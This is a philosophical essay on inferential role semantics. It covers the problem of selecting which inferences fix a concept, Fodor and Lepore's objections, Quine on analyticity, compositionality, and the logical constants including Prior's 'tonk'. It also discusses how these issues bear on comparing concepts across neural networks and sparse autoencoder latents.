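# Which inferences fix a concept, and when two systems share one

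## What an inferential role is and why some of it must be selected

Inferential role semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of language and mind. According to these theories, the inferences that involve a word or concept at least partly determine what the word means or which concept it is. Philosophers also call the family conceptual role semantics, though some reserve that name for a broader view that also counts a concept's links to perception and action.

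The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* presents several arguments for the approach, including these two. First, a device that responds only to red things need not have the concept of red, any more than a thermostat has the concept of heat. It seems the device would also have to treat "red" as excluding "blue" and implying "coloured". Second, a cook may accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. The two expressions refer to the same substance, so any difference in meaning must come from something else, plausibly the inferences a person makes with each.

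One example will serve throughout. Capital letters name concepts, so VIXEN is the concept people use when they think about vixens. Suppose a farmer draws these three inferences:

1. x is a female fox, so x is a vixen.
2. x is a vixen, so x is a mammal.
3. x is a vixen, so x lives near my barn.

She draws the third inference because every vixen she has ever seen had its den behind the barn. If the foxes move to the next valley, she will stop drawing it but go on thinking about vixens as before. The first inference seems different, because if someone refused to call any female fox a vixen, we would suspect that they did not yet have the concept or had attached the word to a different one.

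All three inferences belong to the inferential role of the farmer's concept. Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, defines the inferential role of a sentence as the totality of the inferences to which it can contribute, and the role of a word as its contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it. Applied to concepts, this means that the inferential role of VIXEN includes every inference it takes part in, as premise or as conclusion. Boghossian gives the example that he will infer from "x is a dentist" that x makes a living by tending to other people's teeth and that x is probably rich, but not that x snores loudly at night. The inference about snoring is therefore not part of the role of "dentist", while the one about wealth is, even though being rich is hardly part of what the word means. The barn inference is in the same position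 as the one about wealth.

Naturalists about meaning count as inferences the transitions a thinker regularly makes or is disposed to make, while normativists count those a thinker ought to make or may make. The naturalist reading is easier to apply to machines, because an observer can record a machine's dispositions without first settling what it ought to conclude. But switching to norms does not by itself exclude inferences like the one about the barn. While platinum costs more than gold, anyone may properly infer "x is worth less per ounce than platinum" from "x is gold", yet a jump in the gold price should not change what "gold" means.

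### Some, all or none

A constitutive inference helps make a concept the concept it is, rather than expressing a belief about the concept's subject. Boghossian asks which inferences are constitutive and what property makes them so. This is the selection problem, and in 1994 he wrote that nobody on either side of the debate had a systematic answer to it. The traditional answer is that constitutive inferences are the analytic ones, those valid in virtue of meaning alone. Since W. V. Quine attacked analyticity in 1951, however, many philosophers have doubted that there is a principled class of such inferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014, revised 2026), philosophers have in recent decades grown more hopeful about reviving some version of the analytic/synthetic distinction, though the attempts remain controversial.

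Of the three possible answers, the molecularist's is that only some inferences count. VIXEN depends on its ties to FEMALE and FOX, and perhaps to MAMMAL, but not on any tie to the barn. Most people would give this answer before hearing any philosophy, and it is the one that needs a criterion for which inferences count.

Meaning holism is the view that the meaning of an expression depends on its relations to all or most other expressions in the system, so a holist counts all or nearly all inferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a chain runs from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia", and similar chains connect any word with any other. On this view, a change in the farmer's beliefs about her barn alters her concept BARN and, through inference 3, her concept VIXEN too.

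Atomists hold that no inferences fix a concept's content. They think VIXEN gets its content from some relation to vixens themselves, such as a causal one, and that a thinker could have it without having any other concept. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, even allowed for minds with exactly one belief. Atomism removes the need to select inferences. But if a dog seen at dusk also makes the farmer think VIXEN, the atomist must explain why the thought is a mistake and the concept doesn't cover such dogs too. Words such as "unless" and "of" are harder still to explain, because there is nothing in the world that each could be related to on its own.

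Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, rejects as fallacious the common argument that if some inferences count and no principled line separates them from the rest, then all must count. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest of us, and we do not conclude that everyone is bald. The reply seems right, but it offers limited help to molecularists, who hold that only some inferences count. We know that baldness depends on the amount of hair, but nobody has yet identified the corresponding quantity for inferences, which "female fox" has a lot of and "lives near my barn" has little of.

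The argument for holism has a second gap. Even if the whole role helps to determine the meaning, different roles might still yield the same meaning, just as different sets of votes can produce the same winner. Strong holism needs the further assumption that every difference in role makes a difference in meaning, which requires its own argument. Anyone who wants different thinkers to share concepts has a reason to resist that assumption.

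### Comparing two thinkers

The selection problem becomes pressing when we compare two thinkers. To individuate concepts is to state the conditions under which they count as the same. Suppose we individuate them by whole inferential role, and compare the farmer with a zoologist who has never seen the barn. The zoologist accepts inferences 1 and 2 but not 3, and also infers that a vixen belongs to the dog family, which has never occurred to the farmer. Their inferential roles differ, so by this criterion they have different concepts.

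The same goes for any two people, since no two share all their beliefs. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore list the consequences: no two people ever share a belief, nobody can contradict anybody else, and no one can change their mind, because the sentence a person now rejects no longer means what it meant when they accepted it. Reasoning to a new conclusion also becomes puzzling, because the new belief changes the role of the words in the premises, so the inference equivocates. Psychology would also lose generalisations such as "thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them will try to drink it", because no two people would share that belief.

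The same problem arises for neural networks. The proposal that inferential role gives their internal states content is serious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Piantadosi and Hill defended a conceptual role view of language models in 2022, arguing that human concepts such as *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* depend little on direct perception and that a model can learn the relations among them from text. But two networks that begin training from different random settings will respond differently to some input. Exact copies aside, no two networks share a whole role, and a network that continues training doesn't share one with its earlier version. If sharing a concept required sharing a whole role, we would know without examining any two models that they have no concept in common, in every case of interest.

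A common reply is to require only that concepts be similar, not identical. Block and Gilbert Harman have proposed replacing "same meaning or different meaning" with a gradient. But similarity, unlike identity, is not transitive. If A's concept is identical to B's and B's is identical to C's, then A's is identical to C's. When each concept in a chain is only similar to the next, small differences can add up until the first and last have little in common.

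A deeper problem is how to measure similarity. Between them, the farmer and the zoologist draw four distinct inferences with VIXEN and share two, so a crude score would be 2/4, or 0.5. But counting inference 2 as shared assumes that both mean the same by "mammal". The zoologist infers from "x is a mammal" that x has three small bones in each middle ear, and the farmer does not. For a holist, they therefore have different concepts of MAMMAL and do not share inference 2. Inference 1 fails for the same kind of reason, and the score falls to zero. Both encyclopedias record this objection, which goes back to Fodor and Lepore. It shows that a similarity score needs a way to match up the two systems without presupposing shared concepts, though not that similarity is useless. Block himself concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are.

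### Content and vehicle

To compare networks, we also have to specify what we are comparing. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries the content. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. The content of the farmer's thought concerns a vixen, and the vehicle is some state of her brain.

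Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word "feature" both for a vehicle, which is a thing in the model such as a neuron, and for its content, which is a property of the input such as a curve or a positive sentiment. The confusion matters for comparison because two networks might carry the same content in different vehicles, just as "vixen" and the German "Füchsin" are different words with the same meaning, or carry different contents in similar-looking vehicles.

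Inferential role semantics is one answer to the further question of what gives a vehicle its content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops a related answer for computational systems, in which an internal state gets its content from its causal role, as specified by an abstract model of the computation. On this account, for example, a state represents *vixen* if it switches on when the inputs "fox" and "female" are both present and then produces the output "vixen". The account explains how internal states get their content from inputs and outputs that already have content, and it leaves the content of those inputs and outputs to some other theory.

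### Activations, directions and latents

The vehicles in a neural network are patterns of numbers. A network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron takes a value for a given input. The list of values in a layer is the layer's activation. We can treat it as a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A direction in this space corresponds to a fixed mixture of neuron values.

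Early researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents more properties than it has neurons in a layer, so it spreads them over many neurons as nearly perpendicular directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the simplest version of this, in which each concept has its own vector and the layer's activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present.

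A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network meant to undo the sum. Researchers train it on the activations of the model they want to study. It is trained to rebuild each activation as closely as possible from a large learned dictionary of components, using only a few at a time. Each component, called a latent, consists of a rule for when and how strongly it is active, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

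Suppose the layer has three neurons, and its activation for a sentence about a vixen is (2, 5, 4). The SAE has three latents, labelled "fox", "female" and "farm building". We find each latent's strength by multiplying the activation by the latent's direction, entry by entry, adding the results, and setting any negative total to zero. For "fox" this gives (2×2 + 5×2 + 4×1)/3 = 6.

| Latent | Direction | Strength | Strength × direction |
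|---|---|---|---|
| fox | (2, 2, 1)/3 | 6 | (4, 4, 2) |
| female | (−2, 1, 2)/3 | 3 | (−2, 1, 2) |
| farm building | (1, −2, 2)/3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (2, 5, 4) |

Two latents are active, one is inactive, and the reconstruction is exact. For a sentence about a barn, "farm building" has strength 6 and the other two latents are at zero, so the activation is (2, −4, 4). The first and third neurons have the same values they had for the vixen, so either neuron, viewed alone, would seem to respond to vixens and barns alike. The latents distinguish the two. In real cases, there are more directions than neurons, so the directions interfere with one another. The rule for activity also usually has learned weights and a threshold, and the reconstruction is only approximate. Even so, researchers were using SAEs on models with billions of parameters by the middle of 2024, according to *Understanding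 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

"Latent" and "feature" are therefore different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of "feature" in the field: single neurons, directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit. It is safer to use "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property of the model's representations or behaviour that one or more latents may capture. The toy case shows why, since a different SAE could rebuild (2, 5, 4) just as exactly with a single "vixen" latent pointing in that direction. Williams and colleagues say that, in practice, an SAE yields coarser or finer components depending on the experimenter's choices. They see no principled basis for preferring one set and doubt that there has to be a single correct one.

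The labels are also open to question. Nothing in the arithmetic makes the first latent a *fox* latent, since that label is a claim about content and the table contains only vehicles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes several claims that are easy to confuse here: that a decoder can read a property off the activation, that someone has recovered the direction the network itself uses, and that changing the activation along that direction changes the model's behaviour as expected. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for another.

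The last claim comes closest to inferential role because it concerns what follows from what inside the model. Suppose a language model has learned a good deal from the farmer's diary. Amplifying "fox" and "female" together may make both "mammal" and "barn" more likely continuations. The intervention reveals both effects but not which of them, if either, belongs to the concept.

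## Fodor and Lepore's objection that no principled selection exists

Most of us would like to exclude the barn from the farmer's concept of a vixen. Jerry Fodor and the philosopher of language Ernie Lepore argued in the early 1990s, in a paper and then a book, that nothing entitles us to do so. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. According to inferential role semantics, at least some of the inferences an expression takes part in are constitutive of its meaning.
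2. If only some of them are, a principled difference must separate those from the rest. The obvious candidate is that the constitutive inferences are the analytic ones.
3. Quine showed that there is no principled difference between analytic and synthetic inferences.
4. So either all of an expression's inferences are constitutive or none are.
5. If all are, then no two people mean the same by anything, and the meaning of a phrase no longer depends only on the meanings of its parts. Neither result is acceptable.
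6. So none are, and inferential role semantics is false.

Fodor and Lepore's own conclusion is more cautious than step 6. Their paper's title contains the word "probably", and in its closing pages they leave open whether to abandon inferential role semantics or to bring back analyticity. They also admit that the all-or-none step is a slippery slope argument, and that such arguments are notorious for leading from truths to falsehoods. Block criticized the step for the same fault, using the example of baldness. Their objection therefore depends mostly on Quine's attack on analyticity and on the bad consequences of counting every inference.

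### Quine's case against analyticity

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, divides the statements that philosophers call analytic into two classes. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, because it stays true whatever we substitute for "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" is not a truth of logic, but becomes one if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". We can treat the farmer's inference from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen" the same way. If we replace "vixen" with "female fox", the conclusion repeats the premise, so the inference is analytic provided that the two expressions are synonyms. Quine does not question the truths of logic in this part of the paper. He asks what makes two expressions synonyms and examines the available answers.

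Quine argues that definitions don't generally explain why two expressions, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried man", are synonyms. A lexicographer who defines one as the other is reporting that people already use them alike, so the dictionary entry can't be what makes them synonyms. Philosophers and scientists sometimes define a word in order to improve it, but they too rely on existing synonymies, because they want to preserve the uses of the word that were already clear. Quine allows one exception, for new symbols introduced purely as abbreviations. Such a symbol means the same as the longer expression because its inventor made it so, but few ordinary words began that way.

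Quine also rejects defining synonyms as expressions that we can swap in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. He is willing to set aside trivial failures, such as those in "bachelor of arts" or in a statement about how many letters "bachelor" has. His main objection is that the test is too permissive. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties, we can then swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" everywhere without any loss of truth, although they differ in meaning.

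Adding "necessarily" to the language would exclude such coincidences. "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true, but becomes false if we replace the second "heart" with "kidney". But the test now works only if "necessarily" applies to analytic statements and no others, so we must understand "analytic" before we can use it. Quine calls this argument "not flatly circular, but something like it".

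Some philosophers hoped that the distinction would be clearer in artificial languages with explicit rules, like Rudolf Carnap's. Quine replies that anybody can write down a list of sentences and call it K. From the rules we can learn which sentences are on K, but not why K, rather than some other list, contains the analytic ones. Similarly, an engineer who tagged some of a model's inferences as "definitional" would sort the inferences without explaining what property the tag marks.

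Quine argues that we can't escape this circle by defining analytic statements as those we would hold true whatever we observed, because observations never bear on one statement by itself. If the farmer believes that no fox can get into her henhouse and then sees one inside, she may give up the belief, or she may decide that what she saw was a small dog or a trick of the light. She can keep any statement if she changes enough of her other beliefs. Conversely, she could have reason to give up any statement. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping even the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true.

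So we can't find the constitutive inferences by asking which ones a thinker would keep come what may, because any inference can be kept if we allow drastic adjustments elsewhere, and none is immune to all pressure. Some are still harder to give up than others. The farmer would give up the inference to "lives near my barn" long before the one to "female". Quine can accept this, because he ranks statements by how likely we are to revise them. But the ranking does not separate meaning from belief. A zoologist would give up the claim that foxes descend from earlier animals about as reluctantly as the claim that vixens are female, yet hardly anyone thinks that such descent is part of what "fox" means.

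Quine concludes that nobody has drawn a boundary between analytic and synthetic statements, and that belief in one is an article of faith. Fodor and Lepore's all-or-none step requires the stronger claim that no boundary exists.

### If every inference counts

If all inferences count, the farmer and the zoologist have no concept in common, and the problems with disagreement, change of mind and psychology follow. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, calls this objection "the Old Hat" and shows how widely it applies. Suppose Ann infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and Ben does not. That inference is part of the roles of "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", so Ann and Ben mean different things by all three words. Agreement is nearly as problematic as disagreement, because two people who both accept "Rattling snakes are dangerous" will still differ in some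 other belief about snakes, or about something connected with snakes, and so will mean different things by the sentence.

The objection generalizes to any word. If a word's whole inferential role fixes its meaning, then the word differs in meaning between any two sets of beliefs that differ over a sentence containing it, or over a sentence containing another word to which inferences connect it. Since inferences connect almost all words, almost any single difference in belief is enough to change the word's meaning.

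Fodor and Lepore consider these consequences extravagant, but they do not think the consequences show that the theory is incoherent, and a determined holist could accept them.

Block thinks that a holist can avoid them by separating narrow content, which depends only on what goes on inside the thinker, from wide content, which also depends on the thinker's surroundings. In one of his examples, two people on different planets are exact duplicates and each says "Feynman was a genius". On one planet Feynman was a genius, but on the other he was a front man who got all his lines from somebody else. The speakers' narrow contents are the same, yet only one of them says something true. Block suggests that the whole inferential role fixes narrow content, while something else, such as a causal relation to things in the world, fixes reference and truth. If a man first asserts and later denies that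 toads cause warts, we can conclude that he has changed his mind because the wide contents match, even though his narrow content will have shifted.

This allows for disagreement and change of mind. It helps psychology less, because Block uses narrow content mainly to explain behaviour, and on his view people's narrow contents almost always differ. He allows that some psychological explanations can use wide content, and the one about thirsty people and water may be among them.

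The proposal is also of little help to anyone who hoped to use inferential role to determine when two thinkers share a concept. If wide content is purely a matter of reference, whether they share it doesn't depend on their inferences. Block mentions another view, on which "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus, differ in wide content because they differ in inferential role. But then some differences in role affect what thinkers share and others do not, and we again need a way to tell which.

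### Brown cows

Because a holist might accept instability, Fodor and Lepore offer a further argument, based on compositionality. This is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. They regard it as non-negotiable because it explains three facts about language. Speakers can understand any number of sentences they have never heard. A language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. The parts of a sentence generally express the parts of the thought that the whole sentence expresses.

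Suppose the farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous, but not that cows in general or brown things in general are. The table shows where four of her inferences come from.

| From "x is a brown cow" she infers | Source of the inference |
|---|---|
| x is brown | the structure of the phrase |
| x is an animal | the role of "cow" |
| x is not green | the role of "brown" |
| x is dangerous | her belief about brown cows |

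A person may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" but from neither "brown" nor "cow" alone. So the inferential role of "brown cow" seems to contain something that does not come from the roles of its words. If meanings compose and inferential roles do not, meanings are not inferential roles.

Fodor and Lepore add that replacing inferences with degrees of belief would not help. Hartry Field had proposed to identify a thought's role with how probable the thinker takes it to be, given each of the other thoughts she can have. Suppose the farmer knows of 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that ten things are both, and that she thinks nine of the ten brown cows are dangerous and everything else is harmless. She then puts the chance of being dangerous at 0.9% for a cow, 0.9% for a brown thing and 90% for a brown cow. Her neighbour has the same numbers of cows and brown things in mind, but he thinks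 the dangerous ones are nine white cows and nine brown dogs. His estimates are 0.9% for a cow, 0.9% for a brown thing and zero for a brown cow. They agree on the probabilities for "brown" and "cow" but not for "brown cow", so no rule could compute the probability for the phrase from the probabilities for its parts.

Analytic inferences cause no such trouble. If the meaning of "cow" guarantees the step to "animal", then "brown cow" inherits the step from "cow". An inferentialist can therefore restore compositionality by identifying the meaning of an expression with its role in analytic inferences only, at the cost of accepting the distinction that Quine rejected. This gives Fodor and Lepore what they call an inconsistent triad:

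- The meaning of an expression is its inferential role.
- Meanings are compositional.
- There is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences.

On their account we can keep any two of these but not all three. They point out that this is also awkward for holists. The usual argument for holism has two premises, inferential role semantics and the rejection of analyticity. If there is an analytic/synthetic distinction, the second premise is false, and if there is none, the first is false by the reasoning about brown cows.

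Compositionality supplies only part of the missing distinction. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown" seems guaranteed by the structure of the phrase, whatever Quine said. Fodor and Lepore accept this, and note that Quine hardly discusses such cases. But the structure doesn't distinguish the inference to "animal" from the inference to "dangerous", since neither word occurs in "brown cow". It would do so if the concept COW had ANIMAL as a hidden part. That would make "cow" definable, at least in part, and whether there are facts about what defines what is the point in dispute with Quine.

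### Why whole roles may compose after all

Block objects to the claim that whole inferential roles fail to compose. If an inferentialist counts every inference, the role of "cow" includes the inference from "cow" to "dangerous if brown", so the role of "brown cow" follows from the roles of its parts.

He supports this with an explicit construction. Let the value of a sentence be a pair of sets: the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it. Let the value of a word be the set of values of all the sentences in which it occurs. The value of "Bess is a brown cow" then belongs to the value of "cow", where we can find it by searching the pairs. So there is a function from the values of words to the values of sentences, which is all that compositionality means in formal semantics. The reply also covers probabilities. The role of "This cow is dangerous" is a range of probabilities,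 one for each condition. One of these is its probability given that the cow is brown, on which the farmer and her neighbour disagree even though they agree on the figure of 0.9%.

The obvious complaint is that this construction is a trick, because a word's value already contains the value of every sentence in which it occurs. The construction doesn't explain how someone who knows "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow" on first hearing it. Block agrees. He distinguishes the existence of a function from parts to wholes from an account of how people represent the parts and combine them. Only such an account could explain why we understand new sentences, and he thinks providing it is a job for psychology, not for a theory of what meaning is.

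I think Block is right that the triad, as stated, is consistent. Fodor and Lepore could restate it with compositionality in the stronger, psychological sense, but it is not clear that a theory of meaning has to be compositional in that sense. They need an argument that whole roles could never be part of a psychological explanation, and the farmer's view of brown cows does not provide one.

In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh asks why the inferential role of a phrase has to come from the roles of its words. There is good reason to require that a theory of meaning be finite, since creatures like us could not otherwise learn the language. But a finite theory could include the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" as one of its basic statements. The requirement that every basic statement concern a single word comes instead from our intuition that we understand a sentence by knowing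 what its words mean. That intuition is about ordinary meaning, and nobody supposes that understanding "George is a brown cow" includes knowing that George is dangerous. It covers at most the inferences traditionally counted as analytic. McCullagh concludes that the demand for word-by-word composition has no clear motivation when a theory is meant to cover non-analytic inferences as well.

This seems correct, but it means that McCullagh's inferentialist is no longer explaining what we ordinarily call meaning, and is proposing to replace it with something wider.

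McCullagh also shows how to meet the demand for those who insist on it. He borrows from Robert Brandom the idea that a word's role consists of the substitutions it permits in various sentence frames. The farmer may replace "brown" with "dangerous" in the frame "Bertha is ... and is a cow", but not in "Bertha is ... and is a horse". Even the most ordinary inferences are restricted to certain frames. "John's suit is brown" permits the step to "John's suit is coloured", but "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown" doesn't permit the step to "Nothing in Gerald's room is coloured". The list of special cases is finite, because a brain stores only finitely many beliefs at a time. A language with words for "if" and "and" doesn't need the method at all, because the farmer can believe that if something is brown and a cow then it is dangerous, and the roles of the logical words then permit the inference.

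The special inference could also go into the role of "cow", with "brown" in the frame. McCullagh considers the choice harmless because either description would let us interpret the farmer, much as two different manuals can let us use the same kitchen appliance. The choice matters more when we compare thinkers. Suppose two people have the same dispositions, but one researcher records the first person's link to "dangerous" under "brown", and another records the second person's under "cow". According to these records, the two people differ in both concepts. To compare roles, we would first need a common convention for assigning inferences to words.

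Making roles compose in these ways creates a further problem, because both Block and McCullagh write the farmer's belief about brown cows into the role of a single word. Her neighbour does not share the belief, so the word has a different role for him, and if roles are meanings, the two of them mean different things by it. Compositionality is preserved, but the Old Hat remains unanswered. Fodor and Lepore say that it is preposterous to count "Brown cows are dangerous" as true in virtue of meaning. Block replies that this merely denies what holists believe without arguing against it, and that if Fodor and Lepore support it by saying that people could no longer disagree, they have returned to the earlier objection. He seems to me right that the brown cow example adds nothing to the instability objection's case against counting every inference.

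### What follows if Quine is right

The remaining option is to count only some inferences. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, agrees with Block that whole roles compose, but thinks that only a selective version of the theory is plausible, because of the Old Hat. On his view, then, the theory is plausible only if Quine has not ruled out selection. He distinguishes two things that Fodor and Lepore take Quine to have shown.

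On the first reading of Quine's result, there are no analytic inferences. Boghossian uses a modest notion of analyticity, on which an inference is analytic if its validity depends only on meaning and logic. This notion need not explain where the truths of logic come from. If there are facts about what words mean, as Fodor and Lepore suppose, then there are facts about whether "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same. If they do, the inference from one to the other is analytic. So if there are no analytic inferences, no two expressions mean the same, and it is hard to see how that could be so if there are facts about meaning. On this reading, Quine's result would refute every theory of meaning, including the causal kind that Fodor prefers.

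Fodor and Lepore make much the same point in their book, in a passage that Boghossian quotes. On a theory like B. F. Skinner's, a word gets its meaning from the stimuli that prompt people to say it. If the same stimuli prompt a speaker to say both "dog" and "shmog", then on this theory the two words are synonyms and "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" is analytic. The theory may have plenty wrong with it, but surely we can't refute it just by observing that Quine rejected synonymy. Quine himself might not mind refuting it that way, since he was ready to do without meanings altogether. But anyone who asks whether two systems share a concept assumes there is something to share.

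On the other reading, Quine showed only that we can't explain analyticity in terms of what we know a priori, that is, independently of experience. An inferentialist then can't pick out the constitutive inferences as the ones we know a priori, and needs another way to do it. Her theory is false only if there is no other way, and Boghossian finds no argument for that in Fodor and Lepore's work. They could hardly say that analytic inferences must be knowable a priori, because on a causal theory a speaker might need to investigate to learn that her own words "dog" and "shmog" stand for the same thing.

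In their reply to Boghossian, Fodor and Lepore gave Quine's result a third reading, on which accepting an inference is never constitutive of what a person means. Boghossian points out that this begs the question. Inferential role semantics is the view that accepting some inferences is constitutive of what a person means, so if Quine had shown that there are no such inferences, his result would refute the view without any appeal to compositionality.

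### Constitutive without being analytic

The discussion so far makes the natural assumption that constitutive inferences must be analytic. If a person must accept the inference from "dog" to "animal" in order to mean *dog* by "dog", then the word's meaning seems to guarantee the inference. Boghossian says he once argued this way, but he now thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. The premise shows that anyone who means *dog* by "dog" will treat the inference as valid, but not that it is valid, let alone that the word's meaning makes it valid.

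Block, taking an example from Stephen White, describes a planet where people use "water" for the same stuff as we do, but where water is very rare and most of what they call "liquid" consists of slippery grains of solid matter. They infer "liquid" from "water" just as we do, and the inference may be as central to their use of the word as it is to ours. But given what "liquid" stands for on that planet, the inference takes them from a truth to a falsehood. If this inference is constitutive, then a constitutive inference can be invalid, and therefore not valid in virtue of meaning.

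Block and Boghossian disagree about how much this settles. Block holds that narrow contents can't be analytic because they have no truth values of their own, so someone who believes only in facts about narrow content need not answer Quine's attack on analyticity. Boghossian replies that this settles the matter by stipulation. If narrow contents are not true or false, they must at least be assertible or acceptable, and some of them will then be acceptable because of their meaning alone, which Quine would have disliked just as much. Block answers that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. Their dispute does not affect the more basic distinction between accepting an inference and its being valid, which holds for both kinds of content.

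Block also argues that analyticity would be a poor criterion even if Quine were wrong. The traditional analytic truths about cats are that they are animals, living beings and grown-up kittens. Those about dogs are that they are animals, living beings and grown-up puppies. If we replace the words "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "puppy" with blanks, the two lists are identical, so analytic inferences alone would not distinguish CAT from DOG. Adding that cats are feline and dogs canine only raises the question of what distinguishes "feline" from "canine". To tell the two concepts apart, we would need to include something like the inference from "dog" to "barks", which nobody considers analytic.

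So an inference can be constitutive without being analytic, and the analytic ones would be too few in any case. Boghossian finds another possible criterion, obviousness, in Quine's own later work. Quine thought that if someone rejects an obvious law of logic, the best explanation is usually that they use the logical words differently from us, or that we have translated them badly. He explained this by the law's obviousness, without appealing to truth in virtue of meaning. The same could apply to a fact about dogs, if it were obvious enough. Obviousness shows that analyticity is not the only candidate, but it has clear weaknesses as a general criterion, since it comes in degrees and what is obvious to a zoologist may never have occurred to a farmer.

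### Which premises survive

The claim that some inferences must be constitutive stands, because it is just the view under attack. The claim that only analyticity could distinguish them fails, so the step from Quine's conclusion to "all or none" fails too. The argument about brown cows depends on the instability objection, which remains a strong reason not to use whole inferential roles to decide when two thinkers share a concept.

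Quine's circle also remains a restriction on which criteria an inferentialist can use. Boghossian observes that even if many inferences are valid in virtue of meaning, she can't use that property to pick out the constitutive ones, because her theory is supposed to explain what meaning is. She needs a property that we can recognise without already knowing what the words mean. If she wants to compare two systems, she also can't assume from the outset that some of their words match, which was the mistake in the crude similarity score.

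None of this shows that such a property exists. Boghossian himself allowed that the selection problem might have no solution because, for all he knew, meaning does not depend on inferential role at all. Decades of failure to solve it are some evidence for Fodor and Lepore's conclusion, but not the proof they set out to give.

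## Logical words and the rules that define them

Inferentialists have the best chance of picking out a word's constitutive inferences without already knowing its meaning when the word is a logical one, such as "and", "or" or "if". Causal theories, which already had trouble with "unless" and "of", are also weakest here. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, report that many philosophers regard inferentialism as the only serious account of these words.

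The rules come in two kinds. An introduction rule takes us to a sentence that contains the word, and an elimination rule takes us from such a sentence to something else. The rules for "and" and "or", with A, B and C standing for any sentences, are:

| Word | Introduction | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| and | From A together with B, infer "A and B" | From "A and B", infer A. From "A and B", infer B |
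| or | From A, infer "A or B". From B, infer "A or B" | If C follows from A, and C also follows from B, infer C from "A or B" |

The farmer makes many other inferences with "and". From "There is a fox in the yard and the henhouse is open" she infers that she will lose some hens. The elimination rules give her the two halves of the sentence separately, and she uses her beliefs about foxes and hens to get from there to the conclusion. A zoologist who thinks foxes are too shy to enter a yard will reject the conclusion while using "and" exactly as she does. So the rules let us separate the meaning of "and" from beliefs about foxes, but nobody could find a similar separation for VIXEN.

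The logician Gerhard Gentzen suggested in 1934 that the introduction rules are in effect definitions of the logical symbols and that the elimination rules are consequences of those definitions. If the rules for "and" never lead from truths to a falsehood, they determine that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. The introduction rule guarantees that "A and B" is true if both parts are, and the elimination rules guarantee that both parts are true if "A and B" is.

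Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that the usual rules for "or", "not" and "if" don't fully fix what those words mean. Suppose we count a sentence as true exactly when classical logic can prove it. The rules still never lead from truths to falsehoods, because whatever follows from provable sentences is itself provable. Yet "It is raining or it is not raining" now counts as true although neither half does, and a true "or" sentence is supposed to have at least one true half. Murzi and Steinberger do not think this defeats the idea that rules fix meaning, because other ways of writing the rules, such as adding separate rules for denying a sentence, do fix the standard meanings. But even in logic, whether the rules fix a word's meaning depends on which rules we write down.

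### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior made up a word, "tonk", to show that rules can't create a meaning just by being laid down. Its introduction rule is half of the one for "or", and its elimination rule is half of the one for "and":

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

Anyone who accepts both rules can prove anything in two steps:

1. Vixens are female. (premise)
2. Vixens are female tonk the moon is made of cheese. (from 1, by the introduction rule)
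3. The moon is made of cheese. (from 2, by the elimination rule)

Since B can be any sentence, a speaker who added "tonk" to her language could infer any sentence from any other. Prior concluded that rules of inference are not enough to give a word a meaning, since otherwise "tonk" would have one.

The derivation assumes that we can chain inferences, so that whatever follows from a consequence of A also follows from A. Romero Rodríguez notes that without this assumption "tonk" need not be disastrous, and that Nuel Belnap recognized this in 1962. But most ordinary reasoning depends on chaining, which is a strong reason not to give it up for the sake of "tonk". Most inferentialists have instead looked for a restriction on which rules can define a word.

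### Conservativeness and harmony

Belnap requires that a new word not interfere with what we could already prove. As Hjortland and Standefer explain in *Inferentialism Structure and Conservativeness*, adding a word extends a language conservatively if every inference we can now make between sentences without the word was already available. "Tonk" fails this test because it lets us infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "Vixens are female", and that inference doesn't contain "tonk" and wasn't available before. "And" passes because, whenever we combine two sentences with "and" on the way to a conclusion that doesn't contain the word, we could have kept them separate and used whichever we needed.

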